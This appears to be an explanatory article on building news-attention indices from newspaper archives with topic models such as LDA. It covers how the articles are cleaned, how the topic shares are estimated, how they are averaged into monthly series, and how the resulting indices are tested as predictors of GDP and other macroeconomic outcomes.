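# News-attention indices from topic models as predictors in macroeconomic forecasting

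## What is a news-attention index, and why would a forecaster want one?

A news-attention index is a daily or monthly time series that measures how much of a newspaper's text is about one subject, such as recession, oil, the central bank or health insurance. Researchers estimate it with a topic model, a statistical model that sorts the words of a news archive into subjects without anyone choosing search terms beforehand. Since about 2015, economists at universities and central banks have built these series from Norwegian and American business news and added them to models of GDP, consumption, employment and inflation. They hope that changes in the economy appear in the news before they appear in official statistics. Most of the research addresses the harder question of whether the news contains information that a well-equipped forecaster does not already have.

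### The forecaster's problem

Gross domestic product (GDP) figures are published weeks after the quarter ends and are then revised. The third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September. On 29 October the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, published its first estimate of growth, an annual rate of 3.4%, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). On 25 November *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%. BEA also revised its estimates for earlier quarters of the year. Its estimate of first-quarter growth went from 2.0% to 1.6%, then to 2.1%, and was 2.5% by the end of September.

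The publication lag is the delay between the end of a period and the first official figure for it. For US GDP it is normally about a month, but it can be much longer. After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled its advance estimate for the third quarter and scheduled the first figure for 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended. Figures are also revised after they are published. A vintage is a data series as it stood on a given past date. US growth in the first quarter is 1.6% in the vintage of 1 June 2026 and 2.5% in the vintage of 1 October. Testing how well a model would have done in June therefore requires the June vintage.

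Forecasters fill the gap with a nowcast, an estimate of the current or just-ended period made before the official figure is out. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported that on the day BEA raised its third-quarter figure, with five weeks of the fourth quarter left, GDPNow, the Atlanta Fed's nowcasting model, already estimated that fourth-quarter growth was slowing to 2.9%.

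A nowcast uses whatever data have been published so far, and some series are published later than others. On 10 November a forecaster typically has October's employment report, industrial production only up to September, and share prices up to the minute. In a table with one row per month, these columns end at different rows. This is called the ragged edge; *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007), an early formal treatment of the problem, called it a "jagged edge". Because of these delays, a series that is loosely related to GDP but available today may be more useful than a closely related one that arrives in six weeks. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013), a review of the field, concluded that opinion surveys matter a great deal early in a quarter, when there are no figures yet for output or spending. News could be useful for the same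 reason.

This research often uses FRED-MD, a free monthly database of US macroeconomic and financial series. McCracken and Ng (2021), who built it, describe it in *FRED-QD* as 128 standard series going back to January 1959. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers past vintages from August 1999 onwards, so a researcher can reconstruct the data a forecaster would have had in a given month.

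A dynamic factor model treats many economic series as noisy measurements of a few unobserved common factors, which represent the state of the economy and evolve according to their own equation. An algorithm called the Kalman filter updates the estimated factors as each new figure arrives, even when the latest values of some series have not yet been published (the "ragged edge"). *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions With an Application to Nowcasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2020) describes the New York Fed's nowcast as using such a model with thirty-six predictors.

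### Keeping score

To judge a model, researchers run out-of-sample forecasts. They estimate the model on data up to some past date, predict a period that the estimation did not include, compare the prediction with the outcome, move the date forward and repeat. The result needs a yardstick, and a common one is the AR(1) benchmark, a first-order autoregression, which predicts a variable from its own previous value and nothing else:

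y_t = a + b·y_{t−1} + e_t

Here y_t is growth in quarter t, a and b are coefficients that the forecaster estimates from past data, and e_t is the error.

Suppose that over four quarters the AR(1) misses actual growth by 1, −1, 2 and −2 percentage points, while a model with news series misses by 1, −2, 1 and −1. The mean squared error is 2.5 for the AR(1) and 1.75 for the news model. Taking square roots gives root mean squared errors (RMSEs) of 1.58 and 1.32. The relative RMSE is the news model's RMSE divided by the AR(1)'s, or 0.84, so the news model's error is 16% smaller on this measure, even though it did worse in the second quarter. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a single very bad quarter can determine which model has the lower RMSE.

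An AR(1) is a weak benchmark, so a news model can beat it and still be of no use to a forecaster who already has FRED-MD. She needs to know the incremental value of news, meaning how much accuracy news series add to a model that already contains the conventional data.

### What "attention" measures

News attention is the share of news text in a given period that a topic model assigns to one topic. If a newspaper prints a million words in a month and the model assigns 20,000 of them to its recession topic, attention to recession that month is 2%. *Business News and Business Cycles* (Bybee, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) estimated these shares for 180 topics, using about 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2017. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, which the model infers from the words that tend to appear in the same articles. A person then labels the topic. The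 paper's "oil market" topic, for example, has "opec", "oil minister" and "oil demand" among its key terms. The shares of all the topics add up to one, so attention to one topic can rise only if attention to others falls.

An older approach is to count articles that contain chosen words. The best-known example is the Economic Policy Uncertainty index. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) search ten leading US newspapers for articles that contain "uncertainty" or "uncertain", "economy" or "economic", and at least one policy term ("White House", "Federal Reserve", "Congress", "regulation", "legislation" or "deficit"). They divide each paper's monthly count by the number of articles it ran that month, put the ten series on a common scale, average them, and set the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100. They selected the policy terms using the judgements of students,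 who read 12,000 articles under supervision and recorded which ones discussed policy uncertainty. In quarterly data, the resulting index has a correlation of 0.86 with an index built from the students' judgements.

The partial federal shutdowns of 1995–96 show how such a count differs from a measure of news attention. Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about the shutdowns, but only 1% mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, so their index shows no large spike, as is correct for a measure of economic uncertainty. A topic model with a topic for budget disputes would have shown a surge from the same coverage. In *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020) accept that word counts do well when the researcher knows exactly what to look for, but they argue for topics because a forecaster of GDP usually does not.

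A sentiment score measures the tone of news, whatever the subject. Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2022), in *Measuring news sentiment*, compared scoring methods against articles that human readers had rated from negative to positive. In the San Francisco Fed's *Daily News Sentiment Index*, which goes back to 1980, a higher value means more positive coverage. A higher value in an attention index means only more coverage of a topic, and the news may be good or bad. Heavy coverage of the Federal Reserve, for example, can accompany a welcome rate cut or a panic. A few topics do imply good or bad news by themselves, and Bybee and colleagues name recession, terrorism and natural disasters, but elections and company earnings do not. Larsen and Thorsrud (2015), in *The Value of News*, treat this neutrality as a strength because, they argue, "positive" and "negative" make sense only in relation to some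 outcome, whereas a topic has content of its own. High oil prices, for instance, are good for Norway's exports but bad for its airlines. The drawback is that the forecasting model has to learn from past data whether more coverage of a topic predicts a rise or a fall in the outcome, and that relation may change.

The word "attention" can also be confusing, because in finance it often refers to what investors look at rather than what newspapers print. Da, Engelberg and Gao (2009), in *In Search of Attention*, treat news as an indirect proxy for investors' attention and propose the frequency of Google searches as a direct one. In a later draft, they add that these searches probably reflect the attention of small, retail investors. However, *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search* estimates that 69% of searches for the ticker symbols of S&P 500 firms are unrelated to investing, based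 on 2.7 million website visits that followed such searches. For macroeconomic work, the more basic problem is that search data do not go back far enough to support reliable inference, as Ellingsen and colleagues point out. Their own news archive starts in 1985.

### Why news might help, and why it might not

Newspapers appear daily, so a series built from them has almost no publication lag, and past editions are not revised. Most other daily data come from financial markets, and Ellingsen and colleagues note that the power of these data to predict the wider economy has been unstable. In a daily model of US GDP, Bańbura and colleagues found that daily financial variables did not make the nowcast more precise, so timely data do not necessarily improve a forecast.

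News is broad as well as fast. Newspapers report on trade disputes, political crises and fights over health insurance, for which no statistical office publishes a monthly figure. The 80 topics that Ellingsen and colleagues extracted from 22.5 million Dow Jones articles range from politics and trade to finance and health. This breadth also helps with explanation. Forecasters cannot tell from a fall in share prices what information lies behind it, but Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, could split each movement of a news-based index into the contributions of separate topics.

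Another reason to use news, Ellingsen and colleagues argue, is that it may describe the information households have better than official statistics do, and households base their spending partly on what they expect. They cite earlier work in which news predicted households' inflation expectations well and those of professional forecasters much less well. If news matters for this reason, it should improve forecasts of consumption more than forecasts of business investment, which is roughly what they found.

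However, news coverage is not a random sample of what happens in the economy. Bybee and colleagues describe it as a joint product of what readers want and what news organisations can produce. A colourful takeover battle may fill pages while a slow decline in hiring gets a paragraph. Because these indices measure shares of coverage, heavy reporting on a war or a presidential election lowers measured attention to recession even if the paper prints just as many words about recession as before. Baker and colleagues found that versions of their index from right-leaning and left-leaning papers move very similarly, which offers some reassurance about political slant but not about the other ways in which editors select stories.

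The more serious doubt is that a news-attention index may be redundant, since much business news repeats what a forecaster already knows, such as the employment figures, the Fed's decision or yesterday's fall in shares. Bybee and colleagues found that news attention explains 25% of the variation in aggregate stock returns over the same period. This is good evidence that the topics track something real, but no evidence that they add information a forecaster lacks, because a newspaper that merely reported the market's movements could produce the same correlation. Bybee and colleagues therefore also included attention to recession in a forecasting model alongside share prices, interest rates and measures of uncertainty, and found that it still predicted output and employment.

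News might also move the economy. Larsen and Thorsrud concede that they cannot rule out a self-fulfilling loop, in which the mood of the coverage changes what people do. This is a problem for an economist who wants to know what causes recessions, but a forecaster can tolerate it, because gloomy coverage would precede the downturn whether or not it helped cause it.

### Where the indices came from

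In 2003, David Blei and colleagues introduced latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), now the standard topic model, as a tool for processing language. In 2015, Larsen and Thorsrud expressed surprise at how few economists had tried it. They took 459,745 articles published between May 1988 and December 2014 in *Dagens Næringsliv*, Norway's largest business newspaper, and divided the text into 80 topics, many of which helped to predict output and asset prices. The journal version, *The value of news for economic developments*, appeared in 2019.

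Thorsrud then combined topics from the same newspaper with quarterly GDP in a dynamic factor model to produce a daily index of the Norwegian business cycle. Both projects are based on the hypothesis that if the newspaper describes the economy reasonably well, a topic that takes up more of its space is more likely to matter for the economy. Retriever's *Financial News Index (FNI)*, which tracks Norwegian GDP growth at high frequency, is based on the same idea.

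In the United States, Bybee and colleagues had circulated a draft of their *Wall Street Journal* study by 2019, and they posted the attention series online for download. In 2020, Babii and colleagues added the 180 topics as predictors to a nowcast of US GDP. That same year, Ellingsen and colleagues, two of whom had written the first Norwegian study, estimated topics on the much larger Dow Jones Newswires archive and compared them with FRED-MD in forecasts of GDP, consumption and investment.

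## How does a topic model turn articles into topic shares?

Using newspaper text in a forecasting regression requires choosing which articles to include, reducing them to a table of word frequencies, and estimating from that table how much of each article belongs to each topic. Several of these decisions change the numbers the forecaster uses, though most look clerical. The *Wall Street Journal* project, which Bybee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, is a useful example because its working paper lists the steps in order.

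### Selecting and cleaning the articles

Measured attention to recession can fall because the economy has improved or because the newspaper has added a section on an unrelated subject, such as gardening. To limit the effect of such additions, Bybee and colleagues kept only the three sections that the *Journal* ran throughout their period ("Section One", "Marketplace" and "Money and Investing") and excluded later ones such as "Personal Journal" and "Off Duty". They began in January 1984, because the archive holds only abstracts for earlier years, and stopped in June 2017, just before they bought the data. They also dropped weekend articles, sport, leisure and the arts, pages of data tables, and anything shorter than 100 words. These restrictions left 763,887 articles.

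The next job is to turn prose into terms that a computer can count. Slightly simplified, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete every character that is not a letter, and put the rest in lower case.
2. Remove stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "and" that reveal nothing about the subject.
3. Trim word endings, so that "forecast" and "forecasts" count as one term.
4. Add every pair of neighbouring words as a term of its own, so that "interest rate" counts alongside "interest" and "rate".
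5. Drop any term that appears in fewer than 0.1% of articles, which here means fewer than about 764.

This procedure leaves a vocabulary of 18,432 terms. Because it removes digits, reports of 5% and 10% unemployment look the same. It forms word pairs only after the deletions, so "Chapter 11 bankruptcy" becomes "chapter bankruptcy", which is among the leading terms of the project's bankruptcy topic.

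Other researchers clean the text differently. Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler (2023), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Tail Risk in Real Time*, took 793,013 economics-related articles published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between June 1980 and December 2021, and deleted everything except the nouns. They reason that nouns carry an article's content, while other words carry more of its tone. They then kept the 10,000 terms with the highest term frequency–inverse document frequency scores. A word like "pipeline" scores highly because it occurs often within some articles but in few articles overall, while a word like "year" scores poorly because it appears in so many. The Norwegian project on *Dagens Næringsliv* used the same measure but kept around 250,000 word stems, after removing the country's most common names.

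Vocabulary sizes in this literature differ by a factor of 25, and nobody has shown that one size is right. The choice may not matter much within limits. Adämmer and colleagues report that their forecasting results hold up with 15,000 words instead of 10,000.

### The count matrix

The cleaned archive becomes a table with one row per article and one column per term. Each cell holds the number of times the term occurs in that article. For the *Journal*, the table has about 14 billion cells, nearly all of them zero, because each article uses only a tiny part of the vocabulary. Researchers call this format a "bag of words" because it records which terms an article contains and how often, but not where they appear.

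Forecasters can't put 18,432 word counts into a regression with a few hundred months of data. A topic model replaces those counts with far fewer numbers. With 180 topics, it describes each article by 180 shares and each topic by a probability for each of the 18,432 terms. That comes to about 141 million numbers, a hundredth of the original table. For forecasting, the important reduction is from 18,432 columns to 180.

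### How LDA describes an article

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each article as a mixture of topics. Bybee and colleagues write the model for the term counts of article t as

w_t ~ Mult(Φ′θ_t, N_t)

Here w_t is the article's row in the count matrix and N_t is the number of terms in the article. The vector θ_t holds the article's topic shares, which add up to one. Φ is a table with one row per topic, and row k, written φ_k, gives the probability of every term under topic k. "Mult" stands for the multinomial distribution, which describes the tally from repeated independent draws, as when someone rolls a die many times and counts the faces. The die in this case has 18,432 faces, and the probability of face v in article t is

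p_{t,v} = θ_{t,1}·φ_{1,v} + θ_{t,2}·φ_{2,v} + … + θ_{t,K}·φ_{K,v}

where K is the number of topics. Suppose an article is 70% about recession and 30% about airlines, and that "layoff" has a probability of 1% under the recession topic and 0.4% under the airlines topic. Its probability in this article is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0082. In an article of 500 terms one would expect to find it about four times.

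The same model can be set out as a recipe for producing an archive at random:

1. For each topic, draw a list of term probabilities φ_k from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter β.
2. For each article, draw a list of topic shares θ_t from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
3. For each position in the article, draw a topic according to the shares in θ_t.
4. Draw a term for that position according to the probabilities of the chosen topic, then go back to step 3 until the article has N_t terms.

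The topic shares and the term probabilities must each be non-negative and add up to one. A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of numbers with these properties, so it serves as the prior, the assumption about the numbers before anyone has looked at the text. Bybee and colleagues set both α and β to 1, which makes every possible division of an article among the 180 topics equally likely under the prior.

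A topic model treats each article as if its words had been drawn at random from a mix of topics, then works backwards from the finished articles to find the topics and shares that would have been most likely to produce them. *The Structure of Economic News* (Bybee, Kelly and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the *Journal* study, describes the result as a compromise between giving each topic high probabilities on as few terms as possible and spreading each article over as few topics as possible. These aims conflict because a topic that accounts for a whole article must cover all of its varied vocabulary, while if every topic is narrow, each article needs many of them. The best compromise builds topics from groups of terms that often appear in the same articles.

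Most articles in the *Journal* estimates are mixtures of topics. Bybee and colleagues found that only 18% of articles have a topic with a share above one third. Assigning each article to a single topic would therefore have discarded much of the content.

### Estimation by Gibbs sampling

In principle one could search directly for the topics and shares that make the observed counts most probable (maximum likelihood), but with an archive of this size the computation is unrealistic. Bybee and colleagues use collapsed Gibbs sampling instead. It works on the hidden topic assignment of every single term in the archive, and improves the assignments one at a time:

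1. Give each term in each article a topic at random.
2. Pick one term and set its current assignment aside.
3. Compute a weight for every topic. The weight is the product of two quantities: how common the topic is among the other terms of the same article, and how common this particular term is among everything now assigned to the topic across the archive.
4. Draw a new topic for the term, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
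5. Move on to the next term. After a pass through the whole archive, start again.

In symbols, the weight of topic k for an occurrence of term v in article t is

(n_{t,k} + α) × (m_{k,v} + β) / (m_k + Vβ)

where n_{t,k} counts the article's other terms assigned to topic k, m_{k,v} counts the archive's other occurrences of term v assigned to k, m_k counts all other terms assigned to k, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

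For example, the word "strike" might appear in an article where 30 other terms are currently assigned to the airlines topic and 10 to the unions topic. If the second factor, the term's frequency within the topic, is 0.001 for airlines and 0.01 for unions, then with α = 1 the weights are (30 + 1) × 0.001 = 0.031 and (10 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.11. Ignoring other topics, the model assigns "strike" to unions with a probability of 78%, even though the article is mostly about airlines. The new assignment makes unions slightly more common in the article, which affects the next term's assignment. Over many passes, words that occur together end up in the same topics.

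The *Journal* project made 300 passes. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than its settings. Bybee and colleagues' working paper cites a comparison in which all the main methods fitted about equally well once properly tuned.

### From assignments to shares

Once every term has a topic, an article's share for topic k is a matter of counting. Let n_{t,k} now stand for all the terms in article t assigned to topic k. Then

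share without the prior = n_{t,k} / N_t

share with the prior = (n_{t,k} + α) / (N_t + Kα)

The second formula amounts to adding α imaginary terms to the article for every topic before counting. With α = 1 and K = 180, that is 180 imaginary terms, which can easily outnumber the real ones. Here is what happens to articles in which three quarters of the terms belong to the recession topic:

| Terms in article | Assigned to "recession" | Share without the prior | Share with the prior |
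|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 7/188 ≈ 0.04 |
| 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 151/380 ≈ 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,501/2,180 ≈ 0.69 |

When the prior is included, topics with no terms in the eight-term article make up about 94% of the total. The estimate of 0.75 is also unreliable, because eight terms provide little evidence. The problem is worst for headlines and newswire flashes. The *Journal* project mostly avoids it by excluding articles under 100 words.

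Bybee and colleagues report shares without the prior, but α still affects them because it also appears in the sampler's weights, which influence the topic each term is assigned to. The Norwegian project set α at 50 divided by the number of topics, or 0.625 for 80 topics. That adds 50 imaginary terms per article instead of 180, and would give the eight-term article a share of 0.11.

The difference between the formulas becomes a problem for forecasting when article length changes over time. The share with the prior equals the raw share multiplied by N_t/(N_t + Kα), plus a term that also depends on N_t. If all articles had the same length, the prior would shrink every movement in the series by the same proportion, a regression coefficient would grow to compensate, and the forecast would not change. But if a newspaper starts to run longer articles, its shares with the prior move away from 1/K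 even if the mix of subjects stays the same, so the predictor partly measures article length.

### Naming the topics

LDA returns each topic as a list of term probabilities, with an arbitrary number and no name. The most probable terms often don't help identify the topic, because words like "price" and "company" are common in dozens of topics. Bybee and colleagues therefore rank terms by their probability under the topic divided by their frequency in the whole archive, and read the top ten. One list starts with "bonus", "base salary" and "total compensation", and they call that topic "executive pay".

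The January 2020 version instead divided by the sum of the term's probabilities over all 180 topics. The two methods would rank terms in the same order if every topic took up the same amount of text. When topics differ in size, dividing by archive frequency lowers the scores of large topics' typical words more. The choice of method affects only the words a person sees when naming a topic, not the estimated shares.

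Many of the topic names are hard to dispute, but some topics cover more than their names suggest. The "natural disasters" topic has "katrina" and "tsunami" near the top, but its twenty leading terms also include "fishermen", "fisheries", "salmon" and "beaches", so an article on salmon quotas would raise measured attention to disasters. A topic labelled "Connecticut" combines the state's towns with surnames such as Robinson, Murphy and Johnson. Both topics seem to mix themes, although Bybee and colleagues write that none appear to. Removing common names beforehand, as the Norwegian project did, would probably have prevented the mix in the "Connecticut" topic. Even so, one of the Norwegian topics consists of words like "him", "took" and "never", and is labelled "Unknown".

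### Choosing the number of topics

The researcher has to choose K, the number of topics, before estimating the model. Bybee and colleagues estimated models with 50 to 250 topics, in steps of 10, and compared them.

Their main criterion was the Bayes factor, the ratio of one model's posterior probability to another's, given the text. They compared every candidate with the same reference model, so the candidate with the highest Bayes factor is the most probable. Adding topics does not automatically raise the Bayes factor. Each topic adds 18,431 free term probabilities and another share for each of the 763,887 articles. The criterion averages the fit over all the values these parameters might take, so a larger model scores higher only if it improves that average, not just the best fit.

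The second method was ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the articles into ten equal groups, estimated the model on nine of them, and measured how probable the articles in the tenth were under that model. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. Both methods pointed to 170 to 180 topics, and they chose 180.

Reading the lists led to the same conclusion. With only 50 topics, one list mixes bankruptcy terms ("bankruptcy court", "unsecured creditor") with airline terms ("flight attendant", "continental airline", "twa"). So many American airlines went bankrupt in this period that the two vocabularies often appeared together, and a model with too few topics merges them. Another list combines share flotations, investment banks and Warren Buffett. With 250 topics, the extra ones tend to describe single events.

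The merged airline topic would make forecasting harder. After a terrorist attack, coverage of empty flights would register as coverage of bankruptcy, and no regression could separate the two afterwards. With too many topics, a topic can describe just one event. Its series is then close to zero except for a single spike, from which a forecaster cannot estimate a general relationship.

Many other studies use 80 topics. The number comes from the Norwegian project, which compared models with 20, 40, 60 and 80 topics by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words (lower is better). The scores were 6,630, 5,484, 4,853 and 4,409. The 80-topic model scored best, but 80 was also the largest number tested and the score was still falling, so a larger number might have scored better. The Dow Jones study also used 80, partly because of the Norwegian result and partly because its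 authors had found that topics in much larger models start to cover single events. Adämmer and colleagues then adopted 80 from these earlier studies.

Using 80 topics looks like a convention, though apparently a harmless one. The Dow Jones study reached the same main conclusions with 40 and with 120 topics, and 80 did marginally better than either. Adämmer and colleagues found their results robust to using 100. This evidence is more relevant to a forecaster than Bayes factors, cross-validation or perplexity, which all measure how well a model accounts for text. A model could describe sports coverage better without producing better predictors of GDP.

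### The correlated topic model

An article about inflation is more likely than most to discuss commodity prices too, but LDA's prior cannot represent this tendency. Under a Dirichlet distribution with equal weights on K topics, the correlation between any two topic shares is −1/(K − 1), whether or not the topics are related. For 180 topics, that is about −0.006.

David Blei and John Lafferty's correlated topic model, published in 2007, changes only this part of LDA. As Adämmer and colleagues set it out, the shares of document d now arise in two steps:

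η_d ~ N(μ, Σ)

θ_{d,k} = exp(η_{d,k}) / [exp(η_{d,1}) + … + exp(η_{d,K})]

The model first draws K numbers, positive or negative, from a multivariate normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The second line turns these into positive shares that add up to one. These shares follow a logistic normal distribution. Its advantage is that Σ has a separate entry for every pair of topics, or 3,160 pairs when there are 80 topics. The model estimates these entries from the text.

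With three topics (inflation, commodities, elections), a draw of (2, 2, 0) gives shares of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and a draw of (0, 0, 2) gives 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A positive covariance between the first two topics makes such draws common, so the shares of inflation and commodities rise and fall together from one article to the next. As before, the model then draws a topic for each word position and a word from that topic.

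The logistic normal makes estimation computationally harder. The algebra of the Dirichlet and multinomial distributions together reduces Gibbs sampling to counting, but the logistic normal lacks this property. Adämmer and colleagues use a variational algorithm, which replaces the exact problem with a simpler approximation and optimises that.

The correlated model predicts the words of unseen documents better than LDA does, which supports its assumptions about text but does not show that it produces better economic predictors. LDA's estimated shares can also reflect topics that occur together, even though its prior does not provide for this, because the words of a long article can override the prior. In the *Journal* estimates, which come from plain LDA, Bybee and colleagues found that articles mainly about the Federal Reserve tend to have bond yields, economic growth or mortgages as their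 second topic. The correlated model should help most with short articles, which have few words to outweigh the prior.

### What the weaknesses do to a predictor

Both models ignore word order, so "the recession followed the rate rise" and "the rate rise followed the recession" have identical single-word counts. Counting word pairs preserves fixed phrases such as "health insurance" but not the meaning of a sentence. Attention to recession can therefore be high both when a downturn is approaching and when newspapers are reporting that it has ended. A regression with one fixed coefficient averages over both situations, which pulls the coefficient towards zero and understates how informative the articles were.

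The assumption of independent draws causes a related error. An article that mentions Tyco once will probably mention it again, but LDA treats even the tenth mention as new evidence about the article's topics. Repeating one name can therefore move a topic share further than the article's content warrants.

A second source of error is randomness in estimation. Gibbs sampling starts from random assignments and updates them with random draws, and with this many articles, separate runs may produce different solutions that are roughly equally good. The same topic may be number 12 in one run and number 57 in another, which is only a nuisance. It is worse if one run has a single recession topic while another splits the same coverage between "recession" and "layoffs".

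The size of this variation is largely unknown for the published news indices. The *Journal* topics come from a single estimation. Bybee and colleagues say that models with close to 180 topics look very similar in composition, and the checks by Adämmer and colleagues with other vocabularies and topic numbers support this. But these comparisons change the settings, and they do not measure how closely the recession series from one run follows the series from the next when only the random start differs. Measuring that would be straightforward but slow, since it would involve estimating the model several times, matching topics across runs by the similarity of their term probabilities, and correlating the matched series.

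Forecasters could use the correlation between runs to estimate how much of an attention series is noise. Suppose each run yields the true series plus independent noise of equal variance, and two runs correlate at 0.8. Then a fifth of the variance in either series is noise. In a regression with that series as the only predictor, the coefficient shrinks by a fifth, and so does the share of the outcome's variance that the series can explain. Averaging the matched series over five runs would raise the share of variance that reflects true attention from 80% to about 95%. The effect of noise is harder to calculate with 180 predictors, because methods that select a few topics and drop the rest may select different ones after each run. A finding that one particular topic predicts employment is therefore more fragile than a finding that the topics predict it as a group.

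Topic labels are subjective, but they do not affect the result when a researcher gives all 180 series to a forecasting method. The series labelled "natural disasters" could just as well be called "topic 43". Labels matter when someone chooses a predictor by name, as Bybee and colleagues did with "recession" in their main model, or explains a forecast by pointing to the topics behind it. A misleading label can make such an explanation wrong even though the forecast itself is unchanged.

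Vocabulary also changes over time, but LDA keeps each topic's term probabilities fixed for the whole period. The Federal Reserve topic in the *Journal* model has both "greenspan" and "yellen" among its key terms, which works because the model was estimated on articles from the years of both chairs. A model estimated only on the 1990s would have identified Fed coverage partly by Alan Greenspan's name. Its measure of attention to the Fed would have fallen after he left in 2006, even if the newspaper wrote about the Fed just as much.

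Adämmer and colleagues chose their vocabulary and estimated their topics on articles up to September 1999, then applied them to news up to 2021. This kept later information out of their test forecasts, but it also meant that "covid", a word coined in 2020, is not among their 10,000 terms. Their model therefore classifies pandemic coverage by older words, such as those for hospitals, travel and unemployment. Re-estimating the topics over time would bring in new words, but it can also change the meaning of a series from one estimation to the next.

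Changes in writing style also affect topic shares. Two of the 180 *Journal* topics, one made up of corrections and the other of phrases like "press conference" and "told reporter", trend upwards over the period without any economic cause. Bybee and colleagues consider such topics useful because they absorb changes in language that would otherwise contaminate topics with real content. A forecaster who uses all 180 series still has to guard against them, because over three decades a series that rises steadily will correlate with anything else that rises steadily, such as US output.

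## How do article shares become daily, monthly and quarterly series?

A topic model produces topic shares for every article, but a forecaster needs one number per topic for each day, month or quarter. She has to average the shares across articles, adjust the resulting series, and match it to an outcome such as GDP growth, which has only four values a year. Studies do this in different ways and have rarely compared the results.

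### Three monthly averages

Write θ_{a,k} for topic k's share of article a, and N_a for the number of terms in that article. Bybee and colleagues add up all the terms that the model assigns to the topic during a month, and divide by the total number of terms in that month's articles:

attention by words = Σ_a (N_a · θ_{a,k}) / Σ_a N_a

Adämmer and colleagues take the simple average over the month's articles, whatever their length. If there are A of them,

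attention by articles = (1/A) · Σ_a θ_{a,k}

Ellingsen and colleagues first calculate the topic's share of each day's news, s_{d,k}, and then average over the D days of the month:

attention by days = (1/D) · Σ_d s_{d,k}

Suppose a month has only two days of news. On the first day the newspaper prints 100 articles of 300 words, each 10% about recession. On the second it prints 10 articles of 600 words, each 40% about recession.

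| Rule | Calculation | Attention to recession |
|---|---|---|
| By words | (3,000 + 2,400) / (30,000 + 6,000) | 15% |
| By articles | (100 × 10% + 10 × 40%) / 110 | 12.7% |
| By days | (10% + 40%) / 2 | 25% |

Only the first rule measures news attention literally, as a share of the text. The third gives the highest figure because the quiet day's ten articles count as much as the busy day's hundred, so it is sensitive to public holidays and other days with little news. The second counts a 60-word brief as much as a 3,000-word investigation, although the brief's estimated topic shares are much less reliable. Weighting by words reduces the influence of these poor estimates, but it lets a few very long features move the month's figure.

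The choice of averaging rule affects forecasts only if the relationship between the measures changes over time, for example because the newspaper moves to fewer and longer articles. If attention by days were always 1.7 times attention by words, a regression coefficient would shrink to compensate and the forecasts would be identical. None of the three studies reports forecasts under more than one rule, so the size of the effect is unknown. Measuring it would take little extra work, since all three averages come from the same article shares.

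The same formulas give a daily series if the period is one day, but that series is much noisier. The archive of *Dagens Næringsliv* contains fewer than 50 articles per day on average. With 80 topics, the average topic has a share of 1.25%, while a single article entirely about fishing makes up about 2% of the day's articles. A daily fishing series would therefore jump whenever the newspaper ran such an article.

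### Shares that sum to one

When a newspaper adds pages, its count of recession articles tends to rise even if its priorities stay the same. Dividing by total coverage avoids this increase. Bybee and colleagues point out that using proportions absorbs some of the long-run changes in how much news the *Journal* produces.

The drawback of using shares is that each topic's share depends on all the others. Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 articles in a month, 50 of them about recession, so recession has 5% of coverage. The next month it runs the same amount of ordinary news, again with 50 recession articles, plus 250 articles about a terrorist attack. Recession's share falls to 50 out of 1,250, or 4%.

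A printed newspaper may not be able to add 250 articles. If it has room for only 1,000 and cuts all other subjects in proportion, it runs 37.5 recession articles on average and the share falls to 3.75%. The number of recession articles has then fallen too, but because of the attack rather than an improvement in the economy. Thorsrud (2016), in *Nowcasting using news topics. Big Data versus big bank*, sees limited space as an advantage because it forces editors to choose, and good editing probably strengthens the signal and reduces the noise. That is plausible when editors choose between two economic stories, but less convincing when a war or an attack pushes out economic news of every kind. The terrorism topic in the *Journal* jumped in September 2001, when the United States was already in recession, and this would have lowered measured attention to recession when forecasters needed it.

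A regression that also includes the terrorism series can partly undo the dilution. In the example, terrorism has 20% of coverage, and dividing recession's 4% by the remaining 80% gives back the original 5%. A linear regression can only approximate that division. Measuring recession as a share of economic coverage alone is more direct, but the researcher must then decide which topics are economic.

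Because the shares sum to one, a researcher who knows 179 of the *Journal*'s 180 shares can calculate the last, so she cannot estimate separate coefficients for all 180 in an ordinary regression with an intercept. She can leave one topic out, but each remaining coefficient then measures the effect of moving a percentage point of coverage from the omitted topic to the included one. A coefficient on "recession" means something different if the omitted topic is "elections" than if it is "economic growth".

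### Seasons, trends and scale

Bybee and colleagues describe three patterns in their monthly series. Recurrent topics, such as recession and health insurance, go through long waves of high and low attention. Seasonal topics follow the calendar. Coverage of elections peaks every four years, with a smaller peak in between, and coverage of earnings forecasts rises before each quarterly reporting season. Emergent topics receive little attention until an event triggers coverage. Attention to terrorism stayed high after 2001, while attention to natural disasters jumped with Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 and then fell most of the way back.

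The earnings pattern does little harm in a model of quarterly GDP. If coverage rises by the same amount in the same month of every quarter, it adds a constant to the predictor, which the regression's intercept absorbs. The election cycle is harder to handle because a presidential campaign peaks in one quarter out of sixteen, so a thirty-year sample contains only seven or eight peaks. If two of them fall in recessions, as those of 2008 and 2020 roughly did, election coverage may appear to predict downturns. Comparing each month with the same month four years earlier would remove the regular part of the cycle but lose the first four years of data.

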